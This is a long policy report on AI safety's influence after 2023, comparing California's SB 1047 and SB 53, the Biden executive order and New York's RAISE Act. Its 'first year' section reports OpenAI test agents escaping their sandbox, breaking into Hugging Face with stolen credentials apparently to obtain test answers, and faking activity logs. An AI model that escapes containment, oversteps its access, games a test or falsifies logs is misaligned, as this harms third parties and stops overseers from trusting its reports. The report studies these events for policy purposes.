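# Did AI safety influence on policy grow after 2023? The evidence from laws, codes, institutes and company frameworks

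## The claim that influence shrank, and how to test it

AI safety policy consists of the laws, government programs and company commitments that aim to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of its ideas come from the AI safety community, the researchers, advocates, funders and officials whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. That includes harm from loss of control, when a model acts outside the control of its developer or user. Members of this community work at nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, at universities, in government and at AI companies. Groups concerned with privacy, copyright, discrimination or jobs also try to influence AI policy, as do companies that lobby on all of these subjects.

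A common account is that the AI safety community had its greatest influence in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says that tens of thousands of experts demanded a pause and famous scientists warned of extinction, and then "we moved on." A more political version is that large companies, investors and governments became involved once AI mattered to them, and safety advocates lost the attention they had briefly had almost to themselves. The opposite view is that 2023 produced mostly letters and speeches, and that the rules came later.

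### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws need a more precise definition, so they usually set a threshold for *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. US state laws set it at more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A data center running nonstop at 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach it. Training compute is only a rough measure of how capable a model is, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

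A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy on how it tests for severe risks and responds to any it finds. The state laws define a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable risk that a single incident involving certain listed dangers will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

### What the community asked for in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The letter is best known for the proposed pause, but it also called on legislators to create new AI regulators, track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, require audits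 and certification, establish liability for harm caused by AI, and fund safety research. It quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" independent review might be important before training future systems, and said that point had arrived.

The best-known call for licensing came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who appeared before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman 2023) was milder. It suggested that the government "consider" a combination of licensing or registration requirements above a threshold of capability, with internal and external testing before release and publication of the results. The law firm Pillsbury listed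 senators of both parties as supporters of a federal AI agency, including the Democrats Richard Durbin and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs."

Six days later Altman and two colleagues went further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote that the most advanced projects would probably need an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year. In October the Future of Life Institute and the advocacy group Encode Justice published another joint letter, this one with "licensing" in its title.

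By the end of the year, five large demands were in circulation: a pause, licensing, mandatory testing, developer liability and international oversight. OpenAI's support for some of them should be given less weight, because Altman and colleagues wanted the heavy rules for future systems. In OpenAI's May essay, they described the risks of existing products as similar to those of other internet technologies and argued that models below a high threshold should face neither licenses nor audits. The endorsement placed little burden on the company at the time. But it made licensing a respectable subject in Washington, which the safety community could hardly have done alone.

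### Executive Order 14110

No national legislature enacted any of the five in 2023. The strongest government action that year, at least in the United States, was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, two days before Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The part that mattered most to the safety community was section 4.2. It rested on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. According to the text in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or meant to develop, the most powerful models. The companies had to disclose:

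- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government wrote its own red-teaming guidance, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they learned mainly from biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. Under a separate provision, the department had to propose rules requiring American cloud providers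 to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

Section 4.2 required developers only to inform officials. It did not require them to ask permission before training or to stop after a bad result. The order covered part of one of the five demands, since it let officials see test results. It had no provision for a pause or for licensing frontier models.

### The case for decline

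The Biden order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term. It is one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Another order, issued within days (Federal Register, 2025), directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance."

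Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke in Paris at the AI Action Summit, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the other leaders (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, The Spectator). He was there to talk about "AI opportunity." Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) includes the policy reasoning, such as the belief that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry." *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving commentary, quotes his acknowledgment that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window." The host who introduced NPR's report on the speech, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's* (Shivaram, 2025), said the series of summits was becoming "less and less about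 safety."

Altman, the community's most prominent corporate ally, had also changed his position. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down." Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, noted that Altman had mentioned AI safety dozens of times in his 2023 remarks and that such references were now notably absent. The hearing was about competition with China, which explains some of the change, but the licensing agency was no longer under discussion.

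Anton Leicht, a policy specialist who has written the most developed version of the case for decline, thinks these events have deeper causes, though they could be a temporary setback. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, published by Tech Policy Press seven weeks before the revocation, Leicht (2024) judged that the opportunity for safety policy had been too small for its advocates' ambitions. The governor of California had vetoed the safety bill SB 1047, the executive order was at risk, and the EU had passed its AI Act but used up much political goodwill doing so. Leicht partly blamed timing, because rules against dangers that do not yet exist impose costs immediately and bring benefits later, if at all, so they gain opponents faster than supporters. The essay's harshest claim is that campaigning had not obviously made comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028 more likely.

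After the Paris summit, Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* explained why the methods of 2023 had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew that they did not understand AI and welcomed expert briefings, to which the experts could attach their own recommendations. By 2025 politicians believed they understood the subject, and they could look up which side any given expert had taken over SB 1047. Safety advocates therefore needed ordinary political leverage, and Leicht found three kinds missing. Voters approve of safety rules in polls but do not rank the issue among their priorities. Republicans associate it with Biden, while Democrats have not adopted it. And its demands are too burdensome to pass quietly as technical measures with bipartisan support.

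Leicht therefore advised the AI safety community to be wary of "quick wins," including state bills, because each would tie the community to unpopular regulation and help its opponents in larger fights later. Later events can contradict this argument. If Leicht was right, state safety laws should have proved either trivial or politically ruinous.

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described the same shift as part of a cycle in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Whittlestone wrote that policymakers' interest had "waxed and waned dramatically" and might rise again, perhaps after an incident or a startling new capability. In the meantime, advocates could argue for the issue's importance, develop proposals that truly serve other goals too, such as crisis preparedness, and draft rules to have ready when demand returned.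 This diagnosis is milder than Leicht's, and the evidence of early 2025 fits both, because a temporary dip and a permanent decline would have looked the same at that point.

The most pessimistic title came from within the community. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts published on LessWrong in April 2026, asks whether catastrophe has become both likely and beyond the community's control. The author answers no at the outset. The first post describes the 2024 plan as the author understood it, which was to buy time, mainly through voluntary company commitments to stop at agreed danger signs, and then use moderately powerful AI to help with research on making stronger AI safe.

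Most of the second post concerns what went wrong. Rival companies wrote looser commitments than Anthropic, and Anthropic later loosened its own. Fast AI progress left less time for everything else. The federal government opposed or revoked many of the measures that the author had counted as good signs. *Have we already lost?* also claims that the community no longer has a real existence independent of Anthropic. One reader replied that this was plausible for technical work but false for governance and policy.

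The third post gives grounds for hope. Government safety institutes and company safety teams had mostly survived, concrete dangers had replaced abstract ones, and the American public remained deeply skeptical of AI. However, *Have we already lost?* attributes this skepticism to worries about electricity use and lost jobs, and little of it to fear of catastrophe. The series is about humanity's prospects, a broader subject than influence on policy. Its bad news about policy concerns voluntary promises and the federal executive, which provide little evidence about state laws or Europe's code of practice.

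### Absolute and relative influence

Some of the disagreement arises because "influence" can mean two things. Absolute influence is the amount of policy the AI safety community has brought about, meaning how many safety rules exist because of it and how much they require. Relative influence is the community's share of the total influence on AI policy. One can grow while the other shrinks.

Suppose a country's parliament passes 5 measures on AI in one year, and safety advocates are responsible for 2 of them, or 40 percent. Three years later AI is a major industry, and parliament passes 60 measures, 9 of them the work of advocates. The advocates' absolute influence has more than quadrupled, but their share has dropped to 15 percent. A journalist who counts safety laws would be correct to report a triumph for the advocates, and one who follows the lobbyists would be correct to report that the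 advocates are now a minor presence.

Whether the smaller share matters depends on what the other 51 measures do. If 40 of them deal with copyright, schools and building permits for data centers, those 40 take nothing away from the 9. But if one of the remaining 11 forbids anyone to enforce safety rules, a stronger group has used its larger share to cancel the advocates' gains, and the advocates' absolute influence falls to nothing as well. In the United States, this could happen through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

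Relative influence is harder to measure than the example suggests, because real policies differ in importance and several groups usually contribute to each. The best evidence comes from cases where the community and a richer opponent wanted different things from the same text and one of them got its way. Leicht's argument is mostly about relative influence, as is the claim that larger actors moved in. A list of new safety laws refutes the idea that the community stopped achieving anything, but it does not refute either of these arguments.

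### Content, force, survival and cause

Four tests make the question concrete enough to put to each law, code, institute and company policy.

| Test | Question | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | How much of the original proposal remains? | The central duty is still there in recognizable form | Only the name remains, or duties that developers already met by choice |
| Force | Does it bind anyone? | An outside authority can penalize a developer that does not comply | The developer can ignore or rewrite the rule at no legal cost |
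| Survival | Has it withstood political attack? | It remains in effect after a serious attempt to repeal, override or gut it | Opponents have removed it or emptied it |
| Cause | Who brought it about? | The record shows the community drafting, sponsoring or winning the argument for it, and the result would probably have been weaker otherwise | Others wanted the same rule for their own reasons and would have obtained it anyway |

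Measuring changes in content requires a fixed starting point, either the bill or draft as its sponsors first published it or the list of demands from 2023. A law can keep most of its first draft and still fall far short of licensing if its sponsors had scaled back their aims before drafting it. Either comparison is fair if used consistently. Content also has to be assessed together with force, since a strictly binding statute may require very little of a company.

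A rule that nobody has attacked is untested for survival, so it doesn't count as having passed. Its opponents may not have thought it worth attacking.

Cause is the hardest of the four tests to apply, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. In 2023, for example, OpenAI and some of its critics both asked for licensing, so a licensing law would not have shown whose request had counted. Similarly, if voters push for rules on AI because of their electricity bills, safety advocates may supply the text of a law without having created the pressure for it. Drafting history, sponsorship, money and the testimony of opponents can all help identify the cause, but the conclusions will be less certain than for the other three tests.

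Executive Order 14110 is a good test case because it was issued in the year when influence supposedly peaked. On content, it passes only partly at best, because it required reports to the government where the community had asked for licenses and limits. It did have force, through the Defense Production Act. On cause, Leicht, who is not inclined to praise the movement, treats the order as the safety advocates' achievement and faults them for failing to protect it from partisan reversal. It failed on survival, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature, and the first attempt to do so succeeded.

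The 2023 executive order set a lower bar for later measures to beat than people remember. Its threshold of 10^26 operations did outlast it, though. The order set that figure as a stopgap until the Commerce Department chose something better, and the laws of California and New York now use it to define frontier models.

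## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have made several of the 2023 demands legal duties. It would have been the country's first AI safety statute, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which is now in force. Comparing the two bills gives a good idea of what the AI safety community gave up to get a law.

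### SB 1047 and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the enrolled version of SB 1047, which both houses passed and sent to the governor. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol setting out how the model would be tested and when it would be shut down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or help to cause a "critical harm." Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with limited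 human oversight.

The central rule prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable a critical harm. Developers did not need anyone's permission, as they would under licensing, but their own opinion of the risk did not settle the matter. In a lawsuit, the court could consider how good the company's protocol was, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with competitors' protocols. None of these factors was conclusive, so a company that fully followed a weak protocol could still have broken the law.

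SB 1047 would also have required annual independent audits of each developer's compliance from 2026. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations, including updates to the compute threshold. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 had asked for both audits and the tracking of large pools of computing power, so the bill drew fairly directly on it.

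The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the dangers behind the bill were "hypothetical." Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes his objection that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security." Taken at face value, that objection supports a broader law, but SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, imposes its main duties on fewer companies than SB 1047 would have.

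### The working group's report

Newsom also convened a group of experts to advise on frontier models, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. According to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, a news article from the week of its release, the report found that models' capabilities had "rapidly improved" since the veto and called for more transparency and more independent scrutiny of models. Bommasani and colleagues summed up their approach as "trust but verify."

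In July 2025 a California State Assembly committee analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the dilemma of when to regulate. Rules adopted on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if capabilities jump. Legislators who accept both points can require disclosure, which places little burden on companies and gives the state information on which to base stricter rules later if they prove necessary.

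That argument holds only if the disclosures contain something the state did not already know and somebody can check them. The second condition is the "verify" half of the slogan, which did much worse in the legislature than the "trust" half.

### Drafting SB 53

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a small bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both left over from SB 1047. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. On July 9, three weeks after the working group's report, Senator Scott Wiener announced amendments that greatly expanded the bill, requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, published by his office, presents the new provisions as an application of the report, and this made the bill awkward for Newsom to refuse.

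Negotiations over the summer then weakened the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, wrote that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. They removed a requirement for outside audits, which California took up again in separate laws in 2026. They also made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential, according to the California State Assembly's September analysis (2025). Under the final text's rule on stolen model weights, which Winshell summarized as "no harm, no need to report," a company has to tell the state about a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.

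The Assembly approved the final bill by 59 to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to the roll calls on PolicyRisk. Votes against had fallen by more than half in the Assembly since SB 1047 but had hardly changed in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California praised its "commonsense guardrails" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the governor described the law as a blueprint for other states. Newsom also said that the bill "does a little, not enough," as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The act took effect on January 1, 2026.

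### The two texts compared

The table sets the enrolled text of SB 1047 against the final text of the later law, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt training and every copy it controls | No such duty | Dropped |
| Models that pose unreasonable risk | Release is illegal, as is use beyond training and evaluation | No ban; developer describes how it reviews risks before deployment | Dropped |
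| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit; developer discloses how far outside evaluators took part | Dropped |
| State board | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models approves regulations | No board; Department of Technology recommends new definitions each year | Dropped |
| Compute providers | Must identify large customers and be able to shut off their computing | No duties | Dropped |
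| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Weakened, except in emergencies |
| What counts as an incident | Certain events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophe | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Weakened |
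| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, if there is harm, theft or imminent danger; also injunctions and damages | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not harm follows | Weakened |
| Who is covered | Any developer of a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Full duties only for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Weakened |
| Written safety plan | Developer must write, follow and publish it | Developer must write, follow and publish it | Kept |
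| Loss of control | Covered mainly through crimes committed with limited human oversight | Named as a catastrophic risk in its own right | Strengthened |
| Use inside the company | Covered by the general duties | Separate part of the safety plan, with regular summaries to the state | Strengthened |

Four of the five dropped provisions would have let a court, an auditor, a state board or a cloud company judge whether a model was safe enough. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the developer. The duty that survived best, publishing a safety framework, is the one that companies minded least. According to the act's findings, the major developers had already done this voluntarily, but the law was needed because their reporting was inconsistent and sometimes insufficient. Measured against SB 1047, SB 53 therefore comes close to failing the content test. It passes because it made the frameworks compulsory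 and enforceable, and added some duties that companies had not taken on voluntarily.

SB 53 has much lower maximum penalties than SB 1047, but it allows fines even when no harm has occurred. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $50 million for a first serious violation and up to $150 million for a later one, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. SB 1047's penalties, which were percentages of the computing cost, would have applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the state could have asked a court for an order or other relief, but the bill set no fixed scale of fines. SB 53 therefore punishes disasters less severely, but in one respect it is better suited to preventing them, because the state can seek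 a fine for a missing document or a broken promise before anything goes wrong.

The difference in coverage matters most for young companies. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a laboratory that has raised billions from investors, spends $1 billion on training a frontier model and earns $50 million a year. SB 53 does not require such a laboratory to write a safety framework. The laboratory must still publish about a page of basic facts about each new model (such as the release date and intended uses), report critical safety incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the whistleblower rules. However, SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so as computing gets cheaper it may reach developers that SB 1047 would have missed.

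### What SB 53 added

Two additions in SB 53 address central concerns of the AI safety community. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists three kinds of dangerous conduct by a model: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The third brought loss of control into California law as a hazard that companies must plan for. The other addition requires a developer to tell the state, even if nobody is hurt, when a model deceives the developer in order to defeat its controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

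SB 53's other addition covers developers' internal use of their models. Developers use new systems for their own coding and research, sometimes well before release, so a rule that applied only from release would miss this period. A large frontier developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The company must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it has given the office. SB 1047 required no equivalent report, but the new duty is limited because it covers only assessments the company has carried out, which may be few.

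SB 53 also requires a public report with each new frontier model. In it, large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to sign a compliance statement to the Attorney General. That would have put more personal pressure on executives but given the public less information.

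### How a company's own framework binds it

The act lists ten subjects that a large developer's safety framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased model weights. The developer sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards. According to the Assembly's September analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards." The developer must publish the framework, comply with it, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

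Because the law requires a company to "comply with" its framework, breaking the framework is a violation for which the Attorney General can go to court. Without those words, the framework would be a statement of intentions that a company could abandon with no consequence beyond some bad press. Brookings describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce.

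Suppose a company called Halden earns $3 billion a year. In its framework, Halden promises that before every release, outside biologists will spend four weeks testing whether the new model can give expert-level help with making a pathogen, and that managers will read the results before they decide whether to release it. Halden plans to release a model on March 1, but the biologists are busy until April. Halden releases the model anyway and states in the accompanying report that it completed every assessment in its framework.

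Halden has now broken the law twice, by failing to comply with its own framework and by making a false statement about its compliance. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for each violation, and the court sets the amount based on its severity. The $2 million maximum is less than six hours of Halden's revenue. If the employee who wrote the report honestly and reasonably believed that the test had taken place, Halden has a defense only to the false statement violation. The model turned out to be harmless, but that doesn't affect either violation.

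If Halden's framework had promised outside testing "where appropriate," skipping the test would probably not have violated SB 53. Halden could also have avoided a penalty by deleting the promise in February and publishing the new version with its reasons. SB 53 penalizes companies for breaking their promises but lets them make vague ones, which rewards cautious legal drafting. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether releasing an untested model was reasonable, whatever the protocol said.

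Even so, a company has to publish its framework on its website, even if the framework is vague or shrinking, and journalists, customers and rivals can compare it with the last one. How much this restrains a company depends on how much it cares about its reputation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the act against ten principles of AI governance and called the result "foundational but limited." Other states still copied the publication requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies published safety frameworks as the point on which state bills, from New York to Michigan, are converging.

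Someone also has to find out that Halden skipped the test. The main complaint of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, was that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so it depends on press reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions. The act's text supports this complaint. The Office of Emergency Services can review the incident reports it receives, but the act gives it no power to inspect a laboratory. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted protocol, and the act drops that right.

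### The dispute over whistleblowers

The law relies heavily on insiders, so the September amendments about them drew particular criticism. Winshell (2025) argued in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late changes had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final act protects a "covered employee," someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition excludes most engineers at an AI company. It also excludes contractors and unpaid advisers, who often carry out the tests and whom SB 1047 included if they worked on critical risks.

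Wiener's office promoted the bill in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* as protecting whistleblowers at leading AI laboratories. In July 2026, Wiener defended the law as a whole to KQED, saying it was still strong and describing it as a "meaningful and impactful" bill that the governor would sign. This is an argument about what was politically possible, and it has some weight because the governor had vetoed SB 1047.

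A better reply, based on the text of the act, is that SB 53 adds to protections California employees already had. The state's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report a violation of the law, and SB 53 explicitly preserves it for employees whom the new act does not cover. An ordinary engineer at Halden who reported the skipped test would be protected under the older statute, because skipping the test was illegal. For covered employees, SB 53 requires a large developer to provide an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what it is doing about their complaint. If covered employees sue for retaliation and show that their disclosure contributed to it, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

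SB 53 leaves a gap when a model is dangerous but no law has been broken. Suppose a company is following its framework exactly, but an engineer outside the risk team believes the next model could help someone build a weapon. SB 53 protects a colleague on the risk team who warns the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger, but it does not protect the engineer. SB 1047 would have protected both. Such cases are likely to be common because SB 53 sets so few standards of its own, so Winshell's criticism holds where a warning would be most useful. But "illusion" is too strong a word, because the statute gives the risk team real remedies.

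### The first year

The first public accusation of a violation came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

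OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on lengthy tasks. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report for the same model. The dispute showed much the same weakness as the Halden example, since the company had written an unclear promise and then explained what it meant when it released the model. But the accusation concerned a possible violation of law, which it could not have done a few months earlier. By early December, it had led to no publicly known penalty under SB 53.

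Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies have filed incident reports or internal-use summaries, because the act exempts both from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymized report on incidents each year beginning on January 1, 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

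An attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, prompted that hearing. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. According to KQED, the test environment was isolated except for a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part, Mission Local reported. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

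The AI safety community had been warning about this kind of event, but the Office of Emergency Services concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold." KQED explained that the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

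The statute allows a stricter reading. Its clause on deception doesn't require injury, and the exception covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The research nonprofit METR, which investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. A stricter regulator could have argued that this was deception intended to defeat monitoring. But it would also have had to show that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which OpenAI would surely have contested.

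SB 1047 might have done better. Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill." He is probably right, though this is less certain than the quotation suggests. Two of the pathways fit the attack, namely a model acting autonomously in ways no user requested and a critical failure of technical controls. Neither required that anyone be hurt, and the deadline for reporting was 72 hours. But SB 1047 also required that the incident demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties, $500 million in damage or something comparable. A company could have argued that agents looking for test answers did not increase that risk.

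The audits would have made a clearer difference, because they would already have begun. METR and its partner Redwood Research could study only an 18-day period, and they agreed not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to unredacted documents and a duty to examine compliance. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, made a similar argument to Mission Local. Calvin has an interest in the question, since the California Legislature's floor analysis lists Encode as one of SB 53's three sponsors, but the difference is clear from the text of the two bills.

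Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs." OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had publicly asked California to strengthen it. The article quoted an expert who suspected that stricter rules would also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month for more details about its security, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on November 16. Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the complaint called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI also told investigators that agents had escaped its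 control in tests more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of those cases public, Xinhua reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, and Xinhua lists no claim under SB 53. That choice is understandable, because the older laws allow the state to seek court orders changing how OpenAI works, restitution, and the surrender of profits, in addition to civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. SB 53's enforcement section offers only fines. SB 53 passes the force test, since an outside authority can penalize a developer that breaks its framework, but the state's largest action against an AI company over loss of control relied on laws that already applied to any business in California.

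The fullest study of the law in practice is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published six days before the suit. It judged SB 53 a critical first step but found much of the law's effect still undecided. California has yet to settle which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. Its early decisions are likely to last because companies will build their procedures around them.

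The Carnegie report also identified three needs that the law does not yet meet: to strengthen the outside organizations that evaluate models, to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. The second describes, in mild terms, what happened with Hugging Face. Singer and colleagues are sympathetic to the law, since some of them, including Singer and Cuéllar, also worked on the 2025 report whose approach it follows, so their list of gaps is more persuasive than their praise. They also note that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, so these gaps now matter outside California too.

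SB 53 was still in force in December 2026, despite federal efforts to override state AI laws. By then, its critics in Sacramento wanted more regulation. That month, Bonta and a state senator announced a bill to strengthen the guardrails and slow the development of AI, as CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The bill's "speed limits" resemble the agreed cap on annual growth in frontier capability that OpenAI suggested in a May 2023 essay. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 had attempted such a cap.

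## New York: the RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It began as a bill much closer to SB 1047, but most of its final wording comes from SB 53. It also gained a permanent office to administer it, which SB 53 lacks. Its sponsors were Andrew Gounardes, a state senator from Brooklyn, and Alex Bores, an assemblymember from Manhattan. The AI industry later spent heavily to oppose Bores's campaign for Congress.

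### What the legislature took out

Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on March 27, 2025. As introduced, the bill would have required developers to write and publish a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. It would also have prohibited deployment if it "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or crimes that a model committed with limited human intervention.

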